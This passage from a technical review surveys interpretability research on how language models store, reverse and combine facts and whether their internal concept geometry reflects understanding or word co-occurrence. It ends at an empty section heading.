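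Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a representation shared by a fact and its reversal. They recorded MLP activations at the position where the model fills in the missing entity, and compared the activations for 20 facts with those for their reversals and for other facts. The activations for a fact and its reversal were far apart under both kinds of masking. In masked language modelling, they were about as far apart as the activations for unrelated facts.

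The vectors for a fact and its reversal could be far apart and still have a fixed relationship. In some models of word meaning, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen", and there might be a similar step from any fact to its reversal. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector for each reversal from the vector for the forward fact, then trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. The probe could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts after masked finetuning, and after masked language modelling it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same source.

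Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods probably store the two directions as separate entries, though they note that a linear probe cannot rule out a systematic nonlinear link between them. Distance measurements and the probe gave conflicting results about how models arrange the entries. Facts about the same source were closer together after masked finetuning, but the probe suggests that such grouping is stronger in masked language modelling, and the paper bases its conclusion on the probe.

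The vectors could also differ only because the model is about to produce different words at the position Coda-Forno and colleagues studied, such as a film title in one case and a person's name in the other. This could happen even if both answers came from one stored fact at an earlier point in the network. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that a shared fact should at least make the vectors for the two directions more similar than those for unrelated facts. A causal test would be more convincing. Researchers could switch off the components that produce the forward answer and check whether the model can still give the reverse one.

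### The same facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues noted in 2023 that models can reverse a fact if the prompt contains it. Lampinen and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either finetuned the model on the dataset of invented celebrities or put the whole dataset in the prompt, then compared the probabilities the model gave to four names for each description. The model was right almost every time with the data in the prompt, and almost never after finetuning.

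The untrained model picked the right name out of four about a quarter of the time, as it would by guessing. The finetuned model did worse because it had learned which names serve as answers. Whichever description the question gave, it always preferred names that had come after a description in training to names that had only come before one.

So the model could apply an inverse relation to a fact in its prompt, and finetuning had stored the fact, but the model could not retrieve it in the reverse direction. This points to a retrieval problem more than a missing concept. The proof by Ma and colleagues supports this reading, since their simplified model has the inverse relation and still fails. Calderon and colleagues argue that better prompts can retrieve facts from Wikipedia, but there is little sign that they would help with the invented celebrities, because the right name was no more probable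 than a random one.

The ability to reverse facts in the prompt also has limits, which depend on the model and on how familiar the material is. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy with the data in the prompt fell considerably. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2, given "The son of Michael is John", ranked a wrong name above the correct one as the completion of "The father of John is".

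Lampinen and colleagues also found that finetuning alone produced some reversals on Semantic Structure, where the finetuned model chose the right reversed statement more often than chance. Coda-Forno and colleagues got almost no reversals from next-token training on this benchmark, but they required the model to produce the answer, which is harder than choosing it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped the model choose correctly. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may come to associate eagles with birds through their wings. This would be association, or a combination of separately learned facts, rather than a reversal of the original statement.

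They also used the model's ability to draw inferences from documents in its prompt to improve its training. They had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training documents, then finetuned on these as well. Accuracy on the celebrity reversals rose to nearly the level reached with the data in the prompt, and on some other tests it went higher. The model could therefore work out the reverse facts itself, but could use them later only after writing them down and being trained on them.

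## Whether separately learned facts can be combined

"In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question. Answering it takes two facts: that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in an invented city called Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question. With a chain of thought, a model can look up each fact separately, but if it has to answer immediately, it must identify Hay and find Hay's birthplace in a single pass through its layers.

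Whether a model can combine separately learned facts depends on how it stores them. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to do after reading that word. To work out where Russ's spouse was born, the model has to find Hay before it reaches the layers that can supply the birthplace, because the layers run in a fixed order. The vector from the first lookup must also work as the input to the second. The facts should combine if both use the same representation of Hay, as the conceptual view predicts, but they may not if they are stored as two unrelated mappings.

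### Invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 married couples and a birthplace for one partner in each. They finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on questions about the single facts, with 30 paraphrases of each, and kept the two facts about a couple in separate documents. For 450 of the couples, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, which requires both facts, so that the models could learn to combine them. These questions were answered both with and without a chain of thought. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 couples.

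The models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately. Llama and Qwen assigned the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another question, so there was no sign that they even weakly combined the facts without a chain of thought.

The order of the layers might explain this. If a model stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it finds Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, which should give much better scores than chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order on Llama 3 8B by training the marriages into its lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, but accuracy hardly changed. They then trained the model to represent the bridge entity,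 such as Hay, in layer 10 when it read a phrase like "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether finding the bridge entity would have been enough.

Two changes to the training did produce correct answers. One was to put both facts in the same document. This is weak evidence that the model combined the facts, because such a document links Russ directly to Showing, as Balesni and colleagues point out, so the model could answer from co-occurrence alone.

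The other approach was to make only one of the facts new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, and then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts it needed from pretraining. Without written reasoning, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. No document could have linked an invented person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts.

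### Facts from pretraining

Earlier work had found signs of two-hop recall with real facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested for it in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They examined whether the description made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether strengthening this recall made it use what it had learned about his mother. They found evidence of both steps, but success varied greatly between subjects.

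With real facts, the training text may contain the answer to the whole question. A later study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. By its measure, the best models combined facts in 80% of cases when the entity linking the facts was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. This may be because text describes countries in many ways and gives many facts about each, so a model has more opportunity to form a representation of France than of 1847.

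In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one correct answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku using an attribution graph, which maps how features influence each other and the output. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model internally identified Texas. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, the feature for Texas then combined with one for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues could also manipulate the Texas step, which is causal evidence that the model uses it. Balesni and colleagues note that Haiku had shortcut circuits alongside the two-hop ones, so a single answer can draw on both combination and direct association.

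The Dallas example is one prompt about a famous state. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built a harder test by using numbers to join unrelated facts. One two-hop question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Few documents would contain such a combination, and always guessing the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4, and 60% and 34% for Gemini 3 Pro. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

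The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 written after the question. These numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the model more token positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Some failures therefore occur even though the model has all the facts and can combine them. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning mode directly, so he counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without returning the reasoning, which would have inflated its scores.

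Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts for a more informal test of two OpenAI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. Four of the prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the namesake of Belgrade's airport, and each prompt described Belgrade less directly than the one before.

| What the question names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
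|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, on which Belgrade is the capital furthest downstream | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single prompt, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Subramani suspects Astra does better because it is a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. Experiments with small models suggest why looping could help.

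### Where a new fact has to be stored

In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt studied how a model combines a new fact with one from pretraining. They finetuned OLMo-7B on facts about 20 invented people and 20 cities, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then complete "The people from the city in which John Doe lives speak" with "Japanese". In another version, the model needed the pretraining fact first and the new fact second. The new fact linked a city to a person, and the question mentioned only a landmark in that city.

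They describe the parts that cooperate on such an answer as extractive structures. Informative components hold the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the question into an input that retrieves the fact, and downstream components turn the result, Tokyo, into the answer, Japanese. To find the informative components, they defined a score for the effect of giving a single component $C$ its finetuned weights $W'_C$ and leaving the rest of the model as it was:

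$$\mathcal{I}_C=R[W_C\leftarrow W'_C]-R$$

$R$ measures how well the model answers, for example by the log-probability of "Japanese". For facts like John Doe's city, early and middle MLP layers at the name scored highest, as the usual account of recall predicts. For facts at the end of the chain, late MLP layers at the last token scored highest.

Feng and colleagues then froze some of the layers before finetuning, so the model had to store the new facts in the remaining layers. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among 20 candidates, where 0 is best and random guessing would give 9.5.

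| Frozen layers | John Doe's city | Language of his city | City's person | Person for the landmark's city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two thirds | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last third | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

The model learned the facts perfectly in either part of the network, but it could combine them reliably only when they were stored before the last third. When John Doe's city was stored in the last third, the model could recall "Tokyo" but had too few layers left to get from Tokyo to Japanese. Layer order therefore matters, although Balesni and colleagues showed that the right order isn't sufficient when both facts are new. Facts from pretraining may have an advantage, because Hochman and colleagues found that models can often recall them along several paths that end at different depths.

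### How models learn to combine facts

Finetuning on John Doe's city changes the weights without training the model to answer later questions about languages, but the rest of the network can still use the change to answer them. Feng and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this in pretraining, when the text contains an implication of a fact they have already learned. Training on the implication then strengthens any component that retrieves the stored fact and uses it in the prediction.

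If so, the order of the training data should matter. Feng and colleagues invented two relations, "dax" between people and cities and "wug" between people and animals, and secretly matched each city with an animal, so that anyone who "daxed" Tokyo also "wugged" the tiger. OLMo learned both facts about 80 people, then only the cities of 20 new people. It could work out the new people's animals if it had learned the first 80 people's cities before their animals, or the two mixed together. It could not if it had learned the animals first, even though it had learned all 160 facts in every case. When the animals came first, the model had no stored city to link each animal to, so it could only memorise the animals.

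A test with weight arithmetic supports this explanation. Let $W_F$ be the weights after the model has learned the 80 people's cities, and $W_{F,I}$ the weights after it has gone on to learn their animals. Feng and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same people with reassigned cities, which gave weights $W_{F'}$, and added the difference:

$$W_{\text{graft}}=W_{F'}+(W_{F,I}-W_F)$$

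The new model would give each person's original animal if the difference contained only memorised animals, and the animal that matched the person's new city if it contained the link between cities and animals. The average rank of the matching animal improved from 9.13 to 1.13, and that of the original animal from 8.55 to 3.30, so the model had learned mostly the link, along with some memorised answers. When the difference came from a model that had learned the animals without first learning the cities, the original animal's average rank improved to 0.43, while the matching animal's stayed at 8.38. No training text stated that Tokyo went with the tiger, so the model had inferred the connection from facts about people.

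In 2024, Wang, Yue and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on single facts and on two-hop statements that combined some of them. The models began to answer new two-hop questions only after training that continued long after they had memorised the examples. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The models still failed when the entity linking the two facts had never played that role in training.

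In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 40,000 facts and an eight-layer model. Training included every fact on its own, but the two-hop examples used only 95% of them. The model eventually answered all new questions that combined two facts from that 95%. Later it also improved on questions whose first fact came from the other 5% and whose second came from the 95%. It never learned to answer questions whose second fact came from the other 5%.

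To see why, they replaced the layer 5 vector for the bridge entity with the vector the model produced for the same entity when it came from a different fact. Early in training this made the model answer incorrectly, but later it mostly didn't, and the change coincided with the gains in two-hop accuracy. The model had formed a representation of the entity that no longer depended on which fact led to it, as the conceptual view predicts.

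The problem was in the upper layers. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into a word, so the upper layers never learned to look up Hay's birthplace from an internal representation of Hay. An ordinary transformer therefore needs another copy of the fact in its upper layers, and it acquires one only if training requires it. A looped model reuses its layers, so it can use the same copy twice. With looped layers, accuracy on questions that ended with an unpractised fact rose to 97% when the first fact was practised and 84% when it was not. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

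This largely explains the contrast between invented and real facts. A model learns who created Scala from pretraining text, which gives it many occasions to use such facts when it hasn't just read the word "Scala". It has had no such practice with Hay's birthplace. In the training data of Balesni and colleagues, each bridge appeared in at most one two-hop question. But this doesn't explain all the results, because OLMo could partly use new facts at the end of a chain, such as the person linked to a landmark's city. A large pretrained model may not need to practise with every fact, although a good average rank is also easier to achieve than a correct answer.

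*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* divides the facts a model learns in pretraining into active facts, which support new inferences, and inert facts, which the model can only recall. How well a linear map could read a fact before finetuning was a better predictor of its usefulness for inference than how well the model could recall it, even after controlling for how often the subject appeared.

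Ordinary next-token training may also make it harder for models to combine facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues trained their models to predict only the final answer, whereas a language model is trained to predict every word. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that the word after "Ada's mother's" is a relation, such as "birthplace". Training therefore pushes the vector at that point to predict the relation, but answering the two-hop question requires it to identify the mother. One of their looped models had to find the bridge at that point, and it answered at most 1% of questions about entities that had never served as bridges. When they stopped training the model to predict that word, its accuracy reached 81% to 98% before declining.

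Zhang and Chen also tested a model in which a separate part found the bridge and did not have to predict any words. This model reached nearly 100% accuracy when trained only on final answers. When trained on every word, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell, although it could still recall both facts. Their ordinary looped model failed under both kinds of training, probably because they gave it only two practice sentences per fact, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues used about seven.

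Longer chains of facts are much harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), trained small models on chains of two, three and four facts. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of facts in the chain, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

### Facts in the prompt

A model can combine facts more easily when they are in its prompt than when it has to recall them. Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions about invented couples when the prompt contained the facts, even when they were shuffled among facts about ten other couples. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed, and repeated the tables and the question, it answered every two- and three-hop question and over 75% of the four-hop ones. Having the facts in the prompt makes the task simpler because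 the model only has to match strings. Attention heads can also copy directly from the relevant statements, so the order in which the layers store facts no longer matters.

Smaller models often fail even at this. A later paper in the series by Allen-Zhu and Li tested models on prompts that contained three people's birth years, three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about the birth year of one of these other people. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy fell most of the way to chance when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

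In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied how models that can do such tasks represent the facts. They tested 11 open models on short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, and they did as well when random strings of letters replaced the names.

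In a form of activation patching, Qin and colleagues replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. If the model had stored "has mother Daisy" with Eve's name, it would now have treated Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead it treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The model had a representation of the family structure without the names, and Eve had taken over Beth's role in it. The vector for a name $n$ in a role $s$ was roughly a sum:

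$$a(n,s)\approx\phi_{\text{name}}(n)+\phi_{\text{role}}(s)$$

Qin and colleagues could calculate the difference between two roles from one set of names and use it to swap the roles of two people in another family.

They also tested when the model combines the facts. It might work out Carol's relation to Alice while reading, or store only the two links and join them when a question requires it. They took the vectors for "has daughter Carol" from a prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother and put them into a second prompt, in which Beth was Alice's daughter. If the vectors already contained Carol's relation to Alice, the model should have answered according to the first prompt. In most cases it answered according to the second, so it had stored the two links separately and joined them later. The exceptions were mainly in family trees, where some answers partly followed the first prompt.

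Models may use the order of facts in a prompt to find the one a question asks about. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and compared the vectors at the end of questions about each person. The difference between these vectors depended on the order of the facts, not on the names. In a new list of four facts, adding such a difference made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the fact at the intended position in 84.1% of cases, compared with only 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qin and colleagues found that changing the position signals in their prompts had little effect, but they altered the vectors for the statements, while Zhou studied those at the end of the question. A model might therefore store roles in the statements and still use order to find them.

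Models can easily reverse a fact they have just read in the prompt, but they evidently use different stored information for each direction. Qin and colleagues tested a prompt in which Alice is Beth's mother. They located the keys and values that attention heads use to get from a role to a name, and replaced the values for Alice with those for Daisy. The model then named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter.

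## Whether concepts have an organised layout inside the model

Conceptually organised knowledge requires definite relations between concepts, as well as a common representation of the entity that links two facts. The representation of an owl should be related to those of a bird and an animal, and the representations of the twelve months should form a cycle that the model can use. Researchers have found a good deal of this kind of order in language models, but they disagree about what it means, because methods that only count which words appear together produce much of the same order.

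### Features and sparse autoencoders

In a space of 4,000 dimensions, at most 4,000 features (directions with a recognisable meaning) can all be at right angles to each other, but many more fit if they may overlap slightly. Beckmann and Queloz explain that this overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature also activates others a little. A model can tolerate interference because only a few features matter in any one text, but interference makes single neurons hard to interpret.

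A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to untangle the features. It takes a vector $x$ from one layer of the language model, turns it into a much longer list of activations $f$, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{out}}f+b_{\text{out}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a candidate feature direction, usually with length 1. In its standard form, training minimises

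$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy $x$ through its larger hidden layer. The penalty forces it to represent each vector with a few directions. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction most strongly and try to name what the texts have in common.

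In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to varied descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, and it activated most strongly only when the bridge was present in the input. When they fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Another feature responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Later studies found similarly broad features, including one for eyes (Tarng et al., 2025) that was active on the word for eyes in several languages, on the colon in ":)" and on lines of code that draw eyes.

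Beckmann and Queloz cite findings that the features may fail to generalise beyond the autoencoder's training data, that researchers can misinterpret them, and that some are statistical artefacts. In feature splitting, one concept breaks up into several narrower features, so the number of features isn't a count of the model's concepts. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one, is a particular problem for studying hierarchies. Suppose the vector for an owl is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for birds in general and one for what distinguishes owls. Activating both adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty, while activating a single combined direction adds only $\sqrt2\,\lambda\approx1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours the combined direction, and the autoencoder's bird feature stays inactive for owls even though the model represents them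 as birds.

### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas example, tested whether features that are active in several languages affect Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts activated some of the same features, including ones for smallness and for opposites, while other features tracked the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it answered with the word for "cold" in each language.

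These swaps are stronger evidence than shared activation, because a feature taken from English text changed the answer in French and Chinese. But "small" and its opposite are among the most common words in any language. Oji and colleagues found that most facts about people and places did not transfer from English to Persian in their much smaller model. A model can use the same concept in several languages and still not connect a particular fact to it in one of them.

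### Categories, maps and calendars

Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models represent categories by adding vectors. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe the idea. The vector for a narrower concept keeps the vector for the broader one and adds a refinement at right angles to it:

$$v_{\text{bird}}=v_{\text{animal}}+\delta_{\text{bird}},\qquad v_{\text{animal}}\cdot\delta_{\text{bird}}=0$$

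The change from bird to fish is at a right angle to the animal component, so it leaves that component as it was. Intervening on the model to make "fish" more likely than "bird" should therefore not change the probability that it is talking about an animal. Park and colleagues found this geometry in the vectors that a model uses to turn its final state into words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that their method only handled single-token concepts, so it could not test whether a model represents Babe Ruth as belonging under baseball players. The 2026 study includes such entities and also examines the model's intermediate layers.

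Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2's vectors for places and historical events, and the probes could predict latitude, longitude and dates from them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that models' vectors for the months and the days of the week form circles, and those for historical years lie along a curve. In the paper's own tests, language models' vectors for the 48 contiguous US states varied smoothly across the map.

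The probes worked on held-out names, which is evidence against the model storing concepts in arbitrary positions, as it was when the linear maps found the capitals of new countries. Word co-occurrence could still explain the result, because text about Ohio mentions Indiana more often than it mentions Nevada.

### The same geometry from word counts

The strongest reason for doubt comes from an older and much simpler kind of model. Word2vec, released in 2013, gives every word one fixed vector and learns these vectors by predicting which words appear near each other. It has no layers or attention heads and cannot take account of word order. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that its main version amounts to compressing a table of word counts. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) gives the result: training reaches its best possible score when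 the vector $v_i$ of each word and the vector $c_j$ of each context word satisfy

$$v_i\cdot c_j=\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)-\log k,\qquad \mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of random wrong examples per right one in training. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. If "owl" makes up one in 10,000 words and "bird" one in 1,000, they would make up one in 10 million pairs by chance. If they actually make up one in 100,000, their PMI is $\log 100\approx4.6$.

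Levy and Goldberg assumed that the vectors were long enough to reproduce the whole table. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) cites a later analysis that relaxed this assumption. Real word vectors are much shorter, so they compress the table, though *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) reports that about 300 dimensions reproduce the table closely. Compression keeps patterns that many words share and discards details of individual word pairs.

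Karkada and colleagues showed how this produces a calendar. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Let $C(d)$ be the normalised co-occurrence of two months $d$ months apart, and number the months $j=1,\ldots,12$. If the table is multiplied by a cosine wave with a period of one year, the result is the same wave, scaled by a constant:

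$$\sum_j C(|i-j|)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12}=c\,\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\qquad c=\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}$$

Months co-occur less often in text the further apart they are, counting around the year so that December and January are one month apart. The eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table are the patterns that the table only rescales, and word2vec builds its vectors from those with the largest scaling factors. As a result of the steady fall in co-occurrence, the strongest patterns that distinguish the months are a cosine wave and a sine wave over the year, which have the same scaling factor. Plotting one wave against the other places the months in a circle.

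Years and places are represented similarly, by waves that run along a line for years and across a map for places. A linear probe can approximate a date or a latitude by adding up these waves, and each additional wave makes the estimate more precise. This explains Gurnee and Tegmark's result without assuming that the model needed a map for any task.

Nava and Wyart applied the same reasoning to categories. They used WordNet, a database of English words arranged by "is a" relations, and found that words closer together in its hierarchy tend to appear together more often. A small example shows the consequence. Suppose the normalised co-occurrences are 2 within the plants or within the animals, 1 across the two groups, and 3 for each word with itself:

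$$
M=\begin{array}{l|rrrr}
 & \text{flower} & \text{tree} & \text{bird} & \text{fish}\\
\hline
\text{flower} & 3&2&1&1\\
\text{tree} & 2&3&1&1\\
\text{bird} & 1&1&3&2\\
\text{fish} & 1&1&2&3
\end{array}
$$

The pattern $(1,1,1,1)$, which treats all four words alike, has a scaling factor of 7. The pattern $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which separates plants from animals, has a factor of 3. The patterns that separate flower from tree and bird from fish have a factor of 1. The vectors therefore differ most between plants and animals and less within each group, although the table does not include the fact that a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart proved that this order, from broad divisions to fine ones, holds for larger regular hierarchies under similar conditions. They also found it in word2vec vectors for many parts of WordNet and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. They conclude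 that the right angles found by Park and colleagues are approximate and do not require a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

### Whether this makes the order superficial

An experiment with the months suggests that patterns derived from word counts are not all superficial. Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months appearing together and recalculated the word vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order because the counts with other words carried the information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

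The circle survives because the time of year affects many words. The circle's scaling factor grows with the number of seasonal words, while the deleted counts fill only 144 cells of the table. The vectors for December and January therefore end up close together even though no count records the two words appearing together. This could not happen if learning co-occurrence meant only recording which pairs appear together. Compressing the counts recovered the time of year, which affects the text but is not recorded in any count. Conceptual order can therefore come from co-occurrence, so showing that the order came from counts does not show that the model lacks concepts.

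The result also poses a problem for the conceptual view, because a model can have an organised layout without being able to use it. Word2vec arranges the months in a circle, but it has no mechanism for calculating which month comes five months after November. A map or hierarchy inside a language model is therefore weak evidence of understanding until researchers show that the model uses it. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models do use circular representations for this kind of addition. The feature swaps between languages are also evidence that models use their internal layouts.

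It is also less certain that pair counts produce the layout in large models. The proofs cover word2vec-like models, and the evidence for language models is that their geometry resembles the predictions. Karkada and colleagues deleted the month pairs from a table of Wikipedia counts, which is much easier than removing them from a language model's training text. They also report that when the prompt made clear that the ambiguous word "May" meant the month, the representation of the months became more circular from layer to layer. A single table of counts cannot explain this change.

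### How context moves concepts

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied this effect of context in 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took about 1,000 words and placed each in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that asked for its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The displacement of a word $w$ in context $\tau$ is the difference between its vector there and its vector $r(w,\tau_0)$ in the neutral prompt:

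$$\phi(w,\tau)=r(w,\tau)-r(w,\tau_0)$$

The displacements produced by "sensory properties" differed from word to word, so it did not simply add a fixed vector to every word. The most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues give detailed results, words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words tended to move in more uniform directions than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

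They then tested whether different models move words in similar ways. To predict how a word would move in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they looked up which other words moved like it in Qwen2.5-7B and took a weighted average of how those words moved in Llama. The prediction did not use the word's own movement in Llama. These predictions were consistently better than those from shuffled weights or random vectors, which were close to useless. The method also worked for Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, moved words more like the most capable model in the study did (correlation 0.78). The number of parameters predicted this similarity less well.

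Two controls address the objection about word counts. The models' arrangements of concepts resembled each other much more closely than they resembled word2vec or GloVe, another method based on counts. The models' arrangements also became less alike when Hu and colleagues scrambled the words of the prompts. Pair counts therefore cannot fully explain what the models share. But all these models learned from large and probably overlapping collections of text, so they could share subtler statistics, such as how words behave in whole sentences. The study also did not alter any displacement to see whether the model's answers changed. It is good evidence that context acts on concepts in an orderly way, but weaker evidence that the models rely on this order.

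### From features to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that internal structures of this kind amount to a form of understanding. They start from the common philosophical view that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. A feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge connects many descriptions of one thing. They call this conceptual understanding, the first of their three levels of understanding.

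They anticipate the objection that any system that compresses text will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world. They say that to represent the bridge, a feature must also help cause the model's behaviour towards the bridge, in a way that explains why that behaviour succeeds. As evidence, they cite the experiment that turned the feature up. That experiment is not enough on its own, because turning up an association with the words "Golden Gate" would also make a model talk about the bridge. The case also depends on the feature's response to images, other languages and descriptions that don't name the bridge.

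The second level is understanding the state of the world, which consists of factual links between features. Beckmann and Queloz's best evidence for it is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to produce legal moves. Probes could read the state of each of the 64 squares from its internal vectors, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When the researchers changed a disc in this internal representation, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

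Beckmann and Queloz also plotted the directions that linear probes found for the squares, and neighbouring squares lay next to each other, in rows and columns. They advise caution about this layout because a weaker, more jumbled version appears even when random vectors replace the model's, and because they did not test whether the model uses the layout. The altered moves are much better evidence that Othello-GPT represents a board.

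At the third level, principled understanding, a model replaces many memorised cases with a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock. It first memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through them it also began to solve sums it had never seen. It had learned to place each number at an angle on a circle and to add the angles with formulas such as

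$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

The model therefore came to use one calculation for the sums it had memorised. This level has little bearing on arbitrary facts, such as which sport an athlete plays.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model's cruder mechanisms sometimes prevail over its better ones, and they don't claim that models usually work at the higher levels. They cite a 2025 experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that matter for many kinds of input from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a supplied text. This suggests that a model can have well-organised concepts while storing much of its factual knowledge more like the passages it recites.

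### Correct definitions and wrong applications

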